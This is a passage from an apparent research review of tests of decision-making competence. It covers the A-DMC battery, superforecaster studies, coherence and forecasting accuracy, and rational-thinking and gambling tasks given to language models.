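| Applying Decision Rules | .73 | .67 | .80 | .55 |
| Consistency in Risk Perception | .72 | .65 | .49 | .07 |
| Recognizing Social Norms | .64 | .57 | .40 | .29 |
| Under/Overconfidence | .77 | .80 | .35 | −.03 |
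| Whole index | .83 | .81 | | .50 |

The six tasks are only weakly related, with an average correlation of .15 between pairs in the age-30 sample. The reliability estimate of .81 for the whole index combines the reliabilities of the separate tasks. It means that new questions for the same six tasks would rank people in much the same order. If we treat the six tasks as six questions on a single test, the usual formula for alpha gives only about .51. This figure is a better guide to whether a different set of decision tasks would rank people the same way.

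The reliability of the framing task varies between samples. *Psychometric Properties of the Resistance to Framing Scale* tested 217 people in Indonesia and reported reliabilities of about .70 for the rating questions and .72 for the risky choices. But in an online survey of 506 students in Bulgaria and North America, answers to different framing questions were so weakly related that the researchers had to abandon some planned analyses. A short framing test may therefore be weak evidence of how a person would react to other framings.

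Factor analysis, which infers underlying qualities from the correlations among scores, gave some support for a general competence. In 2007, a single factor accounted for 30% of the variation in the seven tasks. A second factor accounted for another 16%, but the two factors did not match the four skills the tasks were meant to cover. Parker and colleagues later found that a one-factor model fitted the six remaining tasks well at both age 19 and age 30.

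Translated versions of the battery gave broadly similar results. Bavolar tested 508 Slovak students and found one factor that accounted for about 40% of the variation. Liang and Zou (2018), in *Validation of Adult Decision-Making Competence in Chinese college students*, tested 364 students and found a factor that accounted for 28%. Under/Overconfidence loaded only weakly on this factor in both countries, at .27 in Slovakia and −.11 in China.

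### The calibration task inside the battery

That exception is important for AI testing because Under/Overconfidence measures calibration. Forecasting benchmarks already cover this part of the battery, though they use future events instead of everyday facts. If calibration correlated with the other skills, a good forecasting record would be some evidence of them too.

The human data offer little support for this. In 2007, the confidence task's correlations with the other five tasks ranged from −.01 to .31. They ranged from .07 to .15 in Slovakia, from .03 to .15 in the age-30 sample, and from −.11 to .07 in China. The correlations with framing resistance were .23, .12, .03 and −.09, in the same order, so people who were good at judging their own knowledge were at best slightly better at resisting framing.

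Part of the reason may be that the task is a crude measure of calibration. Suppose someone gets 75% of the statements right, and says "100%" for a random half of them and "50%" for the rest. Their average confidence is 75%, so they get a perfect score of 1, although their stated confidence carries no information about which answers are right. The miscalibration term of the Brier score would detect this, because it compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. Most people also score above .90, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

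Scores at age 19 also didn't correlate with scores at age 30, which supports the same conclusion. Average confidence was fairly stable over the 11 years (.54), and so was the percentage of correct answers (.45), but the gap between them was not. The weak correlations with other tasks therefore don't prove that calibration is a separate skill, but they do mean that nobody can use this battery to argue that a well-calibrated person or model will also have the other skills.

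### The Decision Outcomes Inventory

To find out whether high scorers make better decisions in real life, the developers wrote the Decision Outcomes Inventory. It lists 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, and people report which ones they have experienced in the past ten years. For 35 of the outcomes, people first answer a question about whether the outcome was possible, so only those who have taken a plane, for example, can count as having missed a flight. The inventory score is higher when a smaller share of the possible bad outcomes happened, and the 2007 version gave rarer outcomes more weight.

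The correlation between competence and outcomes was .29, so differences in competence accounted for about 8% (.29 squared) of the differences in outcomes. That is modest, but luck and money also affect outcomes such as eviction. According to UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)*, outcomes correlated less with standard ability tests, at .13 for Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, and .15 for a reading test.

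In their 2015 analysis, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff examined each of the 41 outcomes separately. Of these, 33 were less common among people with above-average competence. Among the exceptions, high scorers were clearly more likely to have run up over $5,000 in credit card debt and to have got lost while driving. After the researchers controlled for age and socioeconomic status, competence was still related to eviction, school suspension, repeated speeding tickets and foreclosure, among other outcomes.

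Bavolar notes that framing resistance was the only one of the six tasks that did not predict outcomes in 2007. The task's modest reliability may partly explain this. It may also be that framing rarely determines the kinds of outcomes on the list. Either way, the link between the whole index and life outcomes does not directly support the framing task.

The inventory relies on people to report their own failures, which is an obvious weakness. People with high competence scores might forget more of their failures or be more embarrassed to admit them, which would make their lives look better than they are. The developers reply that people admitted to a surprising number of bad outcomes, perhaps because the long list made each one easier to confess. They also point out that the competence score comes from performance on tasks, so describing oneself favourably cannot raise it. This rules out one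 source of a false correlation, but it doesn't show that the reports are true, and the developers would like to see them checked against other records.

In the Pittsburgh drug study, mothers reported on participants' delinquent behaviour at age 14, such as stealing and running away. Those reports correlated −.33 with participants' scores on the youth test five years later, which is some evidence that the link between competence and behaviour doesn't depend entirely on self-reports. However, the correlation shrank to −.14 after controlling for cognitive ability.

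### The objection that it is only intelligence

That drop leads to the most serious objection, that the battery may largely be an intelligence test. In 2007 the overall score correlated .61 with Raven's matrices and .50 with the reading test. Squaring the first figure gives .37, so more than a third of the variation in decision scores overlaps with a single test of abstract reasoning. Applying Decision Rules, the task with the highest loading, also looks the most like an ordinary reasoning test.

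The developers' main reply concerns incremental validity. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say in their 2020 review that the link with life outcomes remained after they controlled for Raven's matrices, reading, social and economic status and demographics. The review gives no figure, but the published correlations allow a rough calculation for Raven's matrices alone:

(.29 − .61 × .13) / √((1 − .61²) × (1 − .13²)) = .27

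Reasoning ability had so little connection with the outcomes that controlling for it lowers the correlation between competence and outcomes only from .29 to .27. Controlling for the reading test instead lowers it to .25. Wealth and education could explain more of the link. Competence correlated .52 with social and economic status, and in the 2015 analysis, controlling for status weakened the link far more than controlling for age did.

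A second reply is that the competence is stable over time, and cognitive ability doesn't fully explain why. The follow-up by Parker and colleagues included 146 people who took the youth test at 19 and the adult test at 30. Their overall scores on the two tests correlated at .50, and at .33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Without the Applying Decision Rules component, the correlation was still .35. But ability was measured when the participants were about 11, and childhood tests are an imperfect measure of adult intelligence, so some of the remaining .33 could still be due to ability.

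Age differences are better evidence that the battery measures more than fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems and which declines with age. If the battery measured only fluid ability, older people should do worse on every task. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012), in *Explaining Adult Age Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, predicted that older people would do worse on tasks that need fluid ability but at least as well on those that benefit from experience, and found both patterns. In the 2007 sample, age correlated −.20 with framing resistance and −.18 with applying decision rules, but .28 with resistance to sunk costs, perhaps because older people have learned to give up on a bad purchase.

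These results come from comparing people of different ages at one time, so they could partly reflect differences between generations. A later study followed older adults over time and also found only minor declines, according to the University of Leeds notice *Wandi Bruine de Bruin has a new paper on decision making competence*.

The developers have a weaker answer to the charge that the battery measures numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. Someone who sees at once that a 95% success rate is a 5% failure rate has an advantage on the framing task, and several other tasks use percentages or averages. The 2020 review reports that scores correlate with numerical skill. It lists no numeracy test among the controls for the link between scores and life outcomes, so numeracy could explain some of the link that remains after those controls.

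Training studies are also inconclusive. The review describes a high-school history course that improved students' decision-making scores and knowledge of history by teaching them to analyse the decisions of historical figures. This suggests that schools can teach the competence, but it could also mean that the students learned principles that happen to be on the test. The evidence linking scores to life outcomes can't resolve this, because it comes from people who had no such coaching.

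On balance, the battery measures something beyond general ability, but adds little. In the Pittsburgh drug study, adding the adult score to the ability measures explained at most another 3% of the variation in any background or behaviour measure. The youth score added at most 5%.

### The dispute over what counts as rational

Another objection is that the "right" answers are disputable. The battery defines good decisions by traditional theories of rational choice, but people may have good reasons to depart from them. On framing, Parker and colleagues note that speakers tend to describe successful teams by their success rate and failing teams by their failure rate, so a listener can reasonably infer something from the wording. A manager who hears that a team "failed 40% of the time" may be right to suspect that the speaker is unhappy with the team.

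The questions address some of these doubts by stating the circumstances. In one sunk-cost problem, two friends are halfway to a resort when both feel sick, and both would much rather spend the weekend at home. These details remove most of the sensible reasons for driving on, such as not wanting to disappoint the other person. The framing questions contain fewer such details, so someone who reads that a treatment has a "50% chance of failure" might still wonder why the doctor put it that way.

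Another possible defence is that people who follow the rules seem to do better, since those with high scores report fewer bad outcomes. The evidence supports this for sunk costs and consistent probabilities, but not for framing, which did not predict outcomes and whose rule is also the most open to dispute. Some of the other evidence depends on values too. The Pittsburgh drug study counted early sex and cannabis use as signs of poor decisions, and Parker and colleagues accept that these need not be irrational for someone whose beliefs and values support them.

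The developers also acknowledge that the tasks don't measure skill in using shortcuts. An experienced shopper who always buys a trusted brand may choose well without comparing every feature, but Applying Decision Rules doesn't test whether people know when such a shortcut is good enough.

### Perspective-taking and deferral

The battery also covers only a small part of perspective-taking. In Recognizing Social Norms, people estimate how a large group would answer questions, all of them about bad behaviour. They never have to work out what a particular person knows or wants, or make a decision based on it. A person can do well by knowing that almost everyone disapproves of stealing more than of lateness, much as the judges in Cronbach and Meehl's empathy example could do well by assuming everybody is typical.

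The correct answers also change with the population. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* reports that Swedish researchers dropped 6 of the 16 behaviours as inappropriate in Sweden. Someone testing a language model would first have to decide whose opinions it should predict.

Parker and colleagues deliberately left out the skill of working out what the decision is and what the options are, because it is hard to test in a standard way. Forecasting benchmarks don't test this skill either, since someone else writes the questions. The 2020 review recommends adding more principles and skills to the battery, as in the larger Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking.

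No task measures whether people defer to someone who knows more. They can mark "50%" to show that they are guessing, but they can't pass the question on. The closest evidence is a questionnaire on decision styles that the 2007 participants also completed. Competence scores correlated negatively with describing oneself as a spontaneous (−.29) or avoidant (−.21) decider, and positively with describing oneself as a rational one (.22). They had almost no correlation (.03) with a dependent style, which means relying on other people's advice. We should expect roughly this result if the battery gives no credit for asking for help and no penalty for asking too often.

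One true-or-false statement in the confidence task does touch on the subject. People judge whether it is wise to negotiate alone against someone who has a lawyer. Most adults can probably see that it is not, but answering "false" doesn't show that they would call a lawyer when their own money was at stake.

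## Superforecasters in the laboratory: do the parts of good judgment go together?

Calibration had little connection with the other decision skills in the adults who took the A-DMC, but few of them were likely to be exceptional forecasters. Mellers and colleagues instead gave superforecasters, whose forecasting accuracy had already been measured, laboratory tasks that tested other standards of judgment. If the best forecasters also excel at those tasks, a forecasting score might substitute for a broader test.

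### The two surveys

The superforecasters came from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues compared them with regular forecasters, who had entered the same tournaments and done less well, and with undergraduates with no forecasting experience. They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186 respectively. Some forecasters took both.

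Both surveys included a task about words for uncertainty. People read that an event, such as a North Korean missile launch, was "likely", "doubtful" or "almost impossible". They then gave the lowest and highest probabilities the phrase could plausibly mean, along with their best estimate. They counted as consistent if they read a phrase the same way whatever the event, and if the range they gave was narrow. Their discrimination score was the distance between their numbers for "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Discrimination in a Brier score is a different quality, which concerns how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

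The other tasks tested coherence. The first survey had a spy game in which an enemy message used a particular cipher and radio frequency. Players could look up two of four facts: how often the Red team and the Blue team used that cipher, and how often each used that frequency. Knowing that Red uses the cipher 80% of the time is little help without the same figure for Blue, so players needed to look up both teams' figures for either the cipher or the frequency.

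Two medical puzzles then tested for congruence bias and information bias. In the first, a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and the doctor can order one of two tests. People show congruence bias if they choose the test that is more likely to come back positive for the probable disease, even though the other test is more informative. In the second, the doctor can order a scan whose result could not change the treatment, and people who order it show information bias.

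The second survey had five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In one, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 people without the virus. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of having HIV.

| Correct answers | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
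| Spy game | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Avoiding congruence bias | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Avoiding information bias | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Bayes: cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Bayes: die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Bayes: breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Bayes: cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Bayes: HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did significantly better than both other groups on every Bayesian problem, although on average they got only about half of the problems right. When they got a problem wrong, their answers were usually as far off as other people's wrong answers. Superforecasters seem to have done better because more of them knew Bayes' rule, not because they had a better feel for probability.

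The other coherence tasks gave weaker evidence. The three groups did not differ significantly in the spy game, where a random choice would be right a third of the time. Superforecasters avoided information bias far more often than undergraduates, but not significantly more often than regular forecasters. The choice in the congruence puzzle also made little difference, since the better test leads to the right treatment 90% of the time and the worse one 88%.

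On the word task, superforecasters put the two extreme phrases further apart than the other groups did in both surveys. They also gave narrower ranges than those groups in 5 of 10 comparisons in the first survey and all 10 in the second. But the event affected all three groups' readings of a phrase to about the same degree. Mellers and colleagues had predicted only that superforecasters would do at least as well as the others, so ties like this one counted in favour of their hypothesis.

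Treating a narrow range as better judgment is also questionable. People differ widely in what they mean by "possible", so someone good at perspective-taking might give a wide range.

### One skill or several

Mellers and colleagues then looked at whether people who did well on one measure also did well on the others. The correlations among consistency, discrimination and coherence ranged from .08 to .39 and averaged .20. In each survey, the largest was between consistency and discrimination, perhaps partly because both were measured with the word task. The correlations between coherence and the other two averaged only .15. All these figures pool the three groups, which probably makes them higher than they would be within any one group.

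The main evidence for a single skill is a composite score that combined all the measures in a survey. It correlated .46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and .60 in the second. Mellers and colleagues then corrected for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by random error in a test:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

The corrected figures were .73 and .84, and Mellers and colleagues concluded that good judgment may be more unitary than researchers had supposed.

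The correction cannot support that conclusion. It uses Cronbach's alpha as the measure of reliability, and the published figures imply an alpha of about .40 in the first survey and .51 in the second. The less the parts have in common, the lower alpha is and the more the correction raises the result. If the three measures in the second survey had correlated .10 on average, alpha would have been .25, and the correction would have raised the observed .60 to an impossible 1.20. The composite shows that superforecasters tend to do better across these tasks, but several separate skills could explain that.

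### The choice of groups

Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters but made up half of the first sample, and including so many people from one extreme exaggerates a correlation. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about .3 among all forecasters would be enough to produce the observed .46, and one just under .5 would produce the .60. This assumes that accuracy and the composite score both follow a bell curve, and that the other participants were typical of the remaining 98% of forecasters.

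The groups also differed in teamwork and training. Superforecasters worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes, while the regular forecasters in the surveys had worked alone and had no training in probability. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the tournaments' training modules, which warned against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with). The training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. The breast cancer problem is a standard test of base-rate neglect, so superforecasters who had taken the training had already practised for part of the laboratory test.

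Intelligence is another possible explanation. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that cognitive ability was among the main predictors of accuracy, but the correlation was only .23. Weaver and Stewart's 2012 study of college students found that intelligence correlated .17 with accuracy and .28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only link between accuracy and coherence, we would expect them to correlate at only .17 × .28 ≈ .05. Intelligence alone therefore probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' results, though the surveys did not control for it.

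More importantly for this report, neither survey directly tested framing, deferral, or perspective-taking. Even if all the survey tasks measured the same skill, the results would not show that superforecasters have these other skills.

### Coherence and accuracy in other studies

Every incoherent set of probabilities has at least one coherent replacement that is certain to be more accurate. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. Whether or not it rains, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Changing both probabilities to 50% lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. This is a reason to expect coherent people to be more accurate than incoherent ones, but it doesn't show that they are, because it only compares a person's answers with a corrected version of the same answers.

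Most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, but Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that some of them could easily have missed a real link. In one, 125 economists each gave four probabilities about prostate cancer, and the correlation was −.06. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, such a study had only a 21% chance of detecting the link they expected. A study of snooker forecasts could have shown a link where none existed, because it measured coherence and accuracy from the same answers. On two of its three measures, even random answers would have produced a positive correlation.

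Their own experiment avoided both problems. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how many times out of 1,000 three cards from a shuffled pack would show various patterns, such as three different suits. Each set of patterns covered every possibility, so the estimates for a set should have added up to 1,000. The researchers correlated people's coherence on one set with their accuracy on another. None of the 30 correlations in each group was significantly negative, and 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts.

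Zhu and colleagues suggest that people estimate a probability by imagining or remembering examples, and that those who use more examples are more accurate and more coherent. In their model, someone who considers N examples and finds the event in M of them gives the estimate (M + 1) / (N + 2). If an event has a 10% chance, a person who considers one example will say either 33% or 67%, while a person who considers ten and finds the event once will say 17%. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, the estimates for the three would add up to 133% on average with one example per estimate, and to 108% with ten.

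The success of coherence weighting fits this account. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, one of the studies behind the 30% improvement mentioned earlier, gives less weight to people whose answers to related questions contradict one another. This can improve a group forecast even if coherence is only weakly linked to accuracy. Researchers also often adjust each person's probabilities until they obey the rules of probability, as in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. That adjustment can improve accuracy without identifying better forecasters, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how strongly coherence and accuracy are linked.

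### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Finding good forecasters through a tournament takes months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour alternative. It combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions, and its scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. Part of that 75% comes from the forecasting questions, because people who forecast well on some questions tend to forecast well on others. A participant in the original tournament reported, in a newsletter article also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% in an earlier version of the test.

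Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted forecasting accuracy even after Himmelstein and colleagues controlled for general intelligence. This supports the survey result that superforecasters stand out most on Bayesian problems. Still, a third of superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile on the test.

The same project provides some evidence on framing, which the superforecaster surveys lacked. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed a pilot with 170 people and a main study with 1,194. The tests included three A-DMC tasks, one of them Resistance to Framing. In both studies, people's overall performance on the tests correlated about −.7 with their forecasting errors, so those who did well on the tests forecast much better.

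In the pilot, framing resistance had an average correlation of .23 with the other 19 test scores, compared with .42 for Applying Decision Rules. Framing resistance correlated .41 and .46 with two versions of a Bayesian updating task, but only .11 with calibration on general-knowledge questions. It correlated .20 with the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) introduced in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. When Merkle and colleagues simulated a test that always gave people the most informative remaining task next, the framing task tended to come last.

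The method assumed that one number could describe a person's ability on all the tests. Merkle and colleagues say this assumption is surely wrong, and that a test that seems uninformative may measure a separate aspect of forecasting. The framing task may also be a poor measure, since its reliability was modest in other samples. Either way, good calibration is a poor guide to how someone will do on this task.

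### Judgment in written explanations

Karvetski and colleagues tried to measure judgment from the explanations people write. This approach requires neither a track record nor a separate test. They used 55,463 forecasts with explanations from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They had GPT-4o score each explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying and showing extreme confidence. They then used a statistical procedure to combine these scores into the overall score that best predicted accuracy.

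The score correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with a person's accuracy over a season. For older methods of text analysis, the correlations were .06 and .39. The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because of luck, since even a perfectly calibrated 10% forecast looks wrong one time in ten. Across seasons, people's accuracy in the previous season predicted their later accuracy better (.70) than their explanations did (.55).

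The method also worked in a later study with different people and questions, where the correlations were .16 and .46. Those questions resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In both datasets, the score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at separating good ones from the best.

However, a score built to predict accuracy can't measure parts of judgment that don't affect accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues also dropped ten of the sixty patterns because they appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations. These included assessing a source's reliability and disagreeing with teammates, which are both relevant to deciding when to trust someone else's opinion.

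### Why the links may not hold for models

A correlation depends on how the members of a group differ. People differ in intelligence, motivation and perhaps the number of examples they consider, and each can affect both forecasting and other tasks. AI forecasting systems also differ in their access to news, their use of market prices and the corrections their builders apply afterwards. A system that improves its score by copying a market price, as GPT-4.5 largely did on ForecastBench, won't necessarily get better at resisting framing.

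Zhu and colleagues' account explains how even people can become more accurate without becoming more coherent. Expertise may bring someone's underlying probabilities closer to the truth without increasing the number of examples they consider. They cite a study in which more expert doctors gave more accurate estimates that were no more coherent. Web search could have a similar effect on a model. Averaging many forecasts from the same model is more like considering extra examples and might improve both, so accuracy and coherence could go together in some systems and not others.

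The laboratory tasks may also measure something different in models than in people. Versions of the breast cancer problem have been in print since 1982, so a model may have learned the solution from its training data. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the model would use base rates in an unfamiliar case. The same caution applies to written explanations, because a model can learn to write like a careful forecaster without reasoning like one.

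## Rational-thinking tests given to language models

Researchers have given language models many of the tasks that psychologists use to study errors in human thinking. The models often beat people, sometimes with perfect scores, though memorised answers may explain part of their success.

### Intelligence and rationality

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that a person can be intelligent without being rational. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) define rationality as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and taking the actions that best serve one's goals. Intelligence helps with both, and so do habits of thought, which Stanovich and Toplak call thinking dispositions in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. For example, a lawyer who is good at finding flaws in arguments may not look for them in arguments she likes.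 Stanovich and West report that this bias towards one's own side is almost unrelated to intelligence among university students.

Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) tests the habit of checking one's first answer. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Many people say the ball costs 10p. This mistake is easy to make because £1.10 splits neatly into £1 and 10p, and "£1 more" can be misread as the price of the bat. But if the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. If the ball costs x pence, then x + (x + 100) = 110, so x = 5. Most adults can do this arithmetic, so those who get it wrong usually haven't checked. Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard didn't check their answers.

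### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

Stanovich, West and Toplak combined many such tasks in the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), published as a book in 2016. The full version has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, lists the subtests. Some test reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, and others test resistance to tempting answers, overconfidence and framing. The CART also includes questions about money, everyday risks, and belief in astrology and conspiracy theories. Several questionnaires on thinking dispositions don't count towards the score.

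Most A-DMC tasks have a counterpart in the CART. The exception is Recognizing Social Norms, which Stanovich and colleagues left out because it didn't fit their theory of rationality. The CART is therefore broader than the A-DMC but tests even less perspective-taking, and none of its subtests measures whether the test-taker knows when to pass a decision to someone else.

Rational-thinking scores overlap with intelligence more than the theory might suggest. Stanovich and West reported correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and individual reasoning tasks. But in a review of the CART book, Ritchie (2017) pointed out that the full CART score correlated .695 with a combination of three short verbal tests, so the two scores share about half their variation. A total can correlate more strongly with intelligence than its parts do, because random errors on the separate tasks partly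 cancel out.

Ritchie also objected that the book explicitly set aside incremental validity, so it doesn't show that the CART predicts anything an intelligence test would miss. Stanovich and colleagues answer that two correlated abilities can still be worth distinguishing. For example, reading comprehension correlates .6 to .7 with intelligence, yet dyslexia remains a useful concept. That is a good reason to study rationality separately, but it doesn't show what the CART predicts.

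It is also unclear whether each subtest measures a single quality. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a shorter version to 185 Dutch engineering students. All the questions formed a single scale in only two of its 12 subtests, and no group of questions formed a scale in seven. The students left about a fifth of the answers blank, and the researchers counted blanks on the reasoning subtests as wrong, so impatience may have affected the results. Stanovich told Hale (2016) that the CART was a demonstration of concept and not a finished test.

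Scattered Thoughts argues that anyone with the relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to an obvious Bayes question may not notice when a real decision calls for it. This criticism applies even more strongly to language models.

### How "Rationality Check!" tested models

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, adapted dozens of human tests for language models. They used Toplak, West and Stanovich's seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, but not the CART as a whole. They took the framing and sunk-cost tasks from the A-DMC and added tests of logic, probability and overconfidence, several economic games, and questionnaires about emotions, thinking habits and attitudes to risk.

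Most prompts told the model to act like a survey participant, then asked it the questions written for people, almost unchanged. One asked it to imagine being a police officer who must check that everyone drinking beer is over 18. Each of four cards has a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides read "beer", "coke", "22" and "16", and the model had to choose which cards to turn over. The right answer is "beer" and "16", since the other two people cannot be breaking the rule.

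The main experiment covered 20 models, from small open ones with about 6 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues converted most results to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most rational. They took the human scores from various earlier studies, which often tested people under different conditions, so the comparison between models and people is loose.

The instruction to act like a participant also leaves the task unclear. A model might try to give the best answer, or it might imitate a typical person, including the mistakes that person would make.

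### Questionnaires and performance tasks

The benchmark combines performance tasks, such as the card problem, which have right and wrong answers, with self-description questionnaires, in which the model rates statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". The model's ratings determine its questionnaire score, with no check on whether they are accurate.

Zhou and colleagues published detailed cognitive-science results for six models, including newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows three of the six. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published scores, one for the 12 performance tasks and one for the five self-descriptions.

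| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card problem, everyday rules | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card problem, abstract rules | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding patterns in letters | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Deductive logic | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
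| Avoiding the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 12 performance tasks | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Average of five self-descriptions | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The models' advantage over people comes almost entirely from the performance tasks. Models and people score about the same on the self-descriptions, so combining the two kinds of test understates the difference in performance.

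The models' self-descriptions are also hard to believe. On a self-report questionnaire about decision styles, every model scored as more rational than people do, but most also scored as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. This combination is odd because the rational and avoidant styles were related so differently to people's A-DMC scores. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern, and it is doubtful whether such questionnaires measure anything stable in a model.

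Some of the scoring is also disputable. The benchmark rates a model as more rational when it is less willing to take risks, regardless of the possible reward.

The games raise a similar problem. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players get 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and leaves the other with 12. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the benchmark scores a model by how often it defects. Most models scored below people on such games, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the games were too complex for the models. But models generally beat people on another set of games that rewarded cooperation and coordination. A habit of cooperating could explain both results, even if the models understood the games.

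### Gambling and card-sorting tasks

Choices over many rounds give better evidence of how a model decides. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people, mostly young adults in China, on three games. Each person played one game, with the same instructions as the models.

The Iowa Gambling Task tests decisions under uncertainty. Players choose 80 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more each time but have penalties that make them worse in the long run, and players must discover this for themselves. All five models did better than people and learned faster.

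In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Four models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

The Cambridge Gambling Task tests decisions under known risk. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the colour of that box. Three models beat people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. All five models almost always chose the more common colour, while people often did not when the boxes were split six to four.

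The models played differently from people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people used two equally good decks about equally, but each model favoured one of them. In the card-sorting game, most of the models' errors came from sticking to an old rule, while people made more random errors. People bet more when the odds improved, but the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds.

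Whether that last result counts as "near-optimal" depends heavily on the goal. Suppose a player with 100 points bets 95 on the more common colour when the split is six to four. The expected result is 0.6 × 195 + 0.4 × 5 = 119 points, compared with 105 for a bet of 25. But the large bet also has a 40% chance of leaving the player with only 5 points. A model that treated someone's savings this way would be a poor adviser, even if it had the right probabilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that always making the largest bet is unlike healthy human behaviour, and that failing to adjust bets to the odds is associated with addiction and depression.

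### Risky choices and published biases

In a more recent paper, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a sharp divide between two kinds of model. They asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose between gambles, and compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the highest expected payoff.

Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 correlated between .86 and 1 with the agent's choices. The correlations were below .5 for conversational models, which aren't trained in step-by-step reasoning, and .14 for people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

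Conversational models also changed their choices more than reasoning models did when the researchers reordered the options, reworded gains as losses, or replaced stated odds with a list of past results. For example, instead of giving the chance of winning $100, the prompt might list 20 earlier outcomes. Listing past results made the conversational models' choices much less like the agent's, but had only a moderate effect on reasoning models.

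The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think these pairs made people especially likely to choose options with lower average payoffs. Such choices are not always mistakes. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $60 to a 70% chance of $100 gives up $10 on average, but may have a good reason to want certainty.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 16 published questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences, and asked each question 100 times. On the belief questions, such as how much to trust a small sample, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, and its predecessor to two. On the preference questions, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer to four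 of the six, and the older Claude 2 to one.

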